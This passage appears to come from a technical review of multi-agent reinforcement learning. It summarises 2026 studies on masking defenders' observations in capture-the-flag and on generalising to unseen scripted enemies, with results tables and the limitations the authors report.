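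The two pursuers always share their observations, so they never disagree about whether the evader has switched policy. The evader keeps the same policy throughout each game. A decentralised team facing an opponent that switches policy during a game would have a harder task.

### Choosing what each defender sees

In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) give the defenders a single policy and vary what each of them can see. Before the game, a central program hides parts of the map from each defender. Each defender then acts on its own, without exchanging messages. The attackers see everything and choose from three policies: take the shortest path, keep away from defenders, or plan a few steps ahead.

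Hiding information can help because it changes what a fixed rule does. Under one rule, each defender moves towards the nearest attacker and stands still if it sees none. In a small grid example, a mask that hid the attacker at the right moment kept the defender at a useful post, and captures fell from one to zero.

Frost and colleagues look for the worst case over the attackers' three policies, not the average. Their program adds sets of masks one at a time, along with the attackers' best replies, as Celli and Gatti do with joint plans. The defence then draws one set of masks for the whole team, so its strategy is correlated. Each row of the next table gives the average number of captures by two attackers against two defenders over ten random starting positions.

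| Defenders' rule | Places on the map | Full view | Random masks | Chosen masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags | 100 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags | 200 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

The chosen masks cut captures by 38% to 54%. Random masks did not help, so the gain came from the choice of what to hide. The results varied a good deal with the starting positions, and the program found no improvement for some of them.

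The guarantee is again limited to the library. In one run reported in detail, every attacker policy the program added immediately became the attackers' most frequent choice, which suggests that the masks suited only the attackers already considered. Frost and colleagues describe this overfitting as a critical limitation. They did not test the masks against attackers outside the library.

### Opponents outside the library

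In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) tested teams against new opponents in simulated battles between two groups of units. They created 189 variants by combining 63 scripted enemy strategies with three starting distances. Each team trained on 3, 10 or 30 variants, then played both those and variants it had not seen. The table gives the average share of battles won.

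| Training method | Variants met in training | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard centralised training with decentralised execution | 61.0% | 34.5% |
| The same, with a network that infers the variant from past observations | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Training against disturbed actions | 40.1% | 15.3% |
| LEICA, the new method | 78.2% | 59.5% |

In the second row, as in the pursuit results, recognising the opponent helped only a little. LEICA also rewards each unit for changes it can make directly, such as moving, when they influence how the enemy behaves next. Even after training on 30 variants, its success rate on new variants was only 33.9%.

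The method in the third row prepares for the worst disturbance to the actions, not the most damaging enemy strategy, so its poor results don't show that preparing for the worst opponent would fail. Kim and colleagues left learning opponents out of their main tests, and their scripted enemies react to the team's positions but never change strategy to exploit the team. Scripted enemies may also be a poor guide to learning opponents, as they were for the net-carrying drones that Gavin and Bronz trained.

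A library can also grow during use. The survey *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes agents that detect unfamiliar behaviour, learn a response and add it to their library. In a decentralised team, all the robots would need to add compatible responses, and an opponent could keep using the new tactic until they did.
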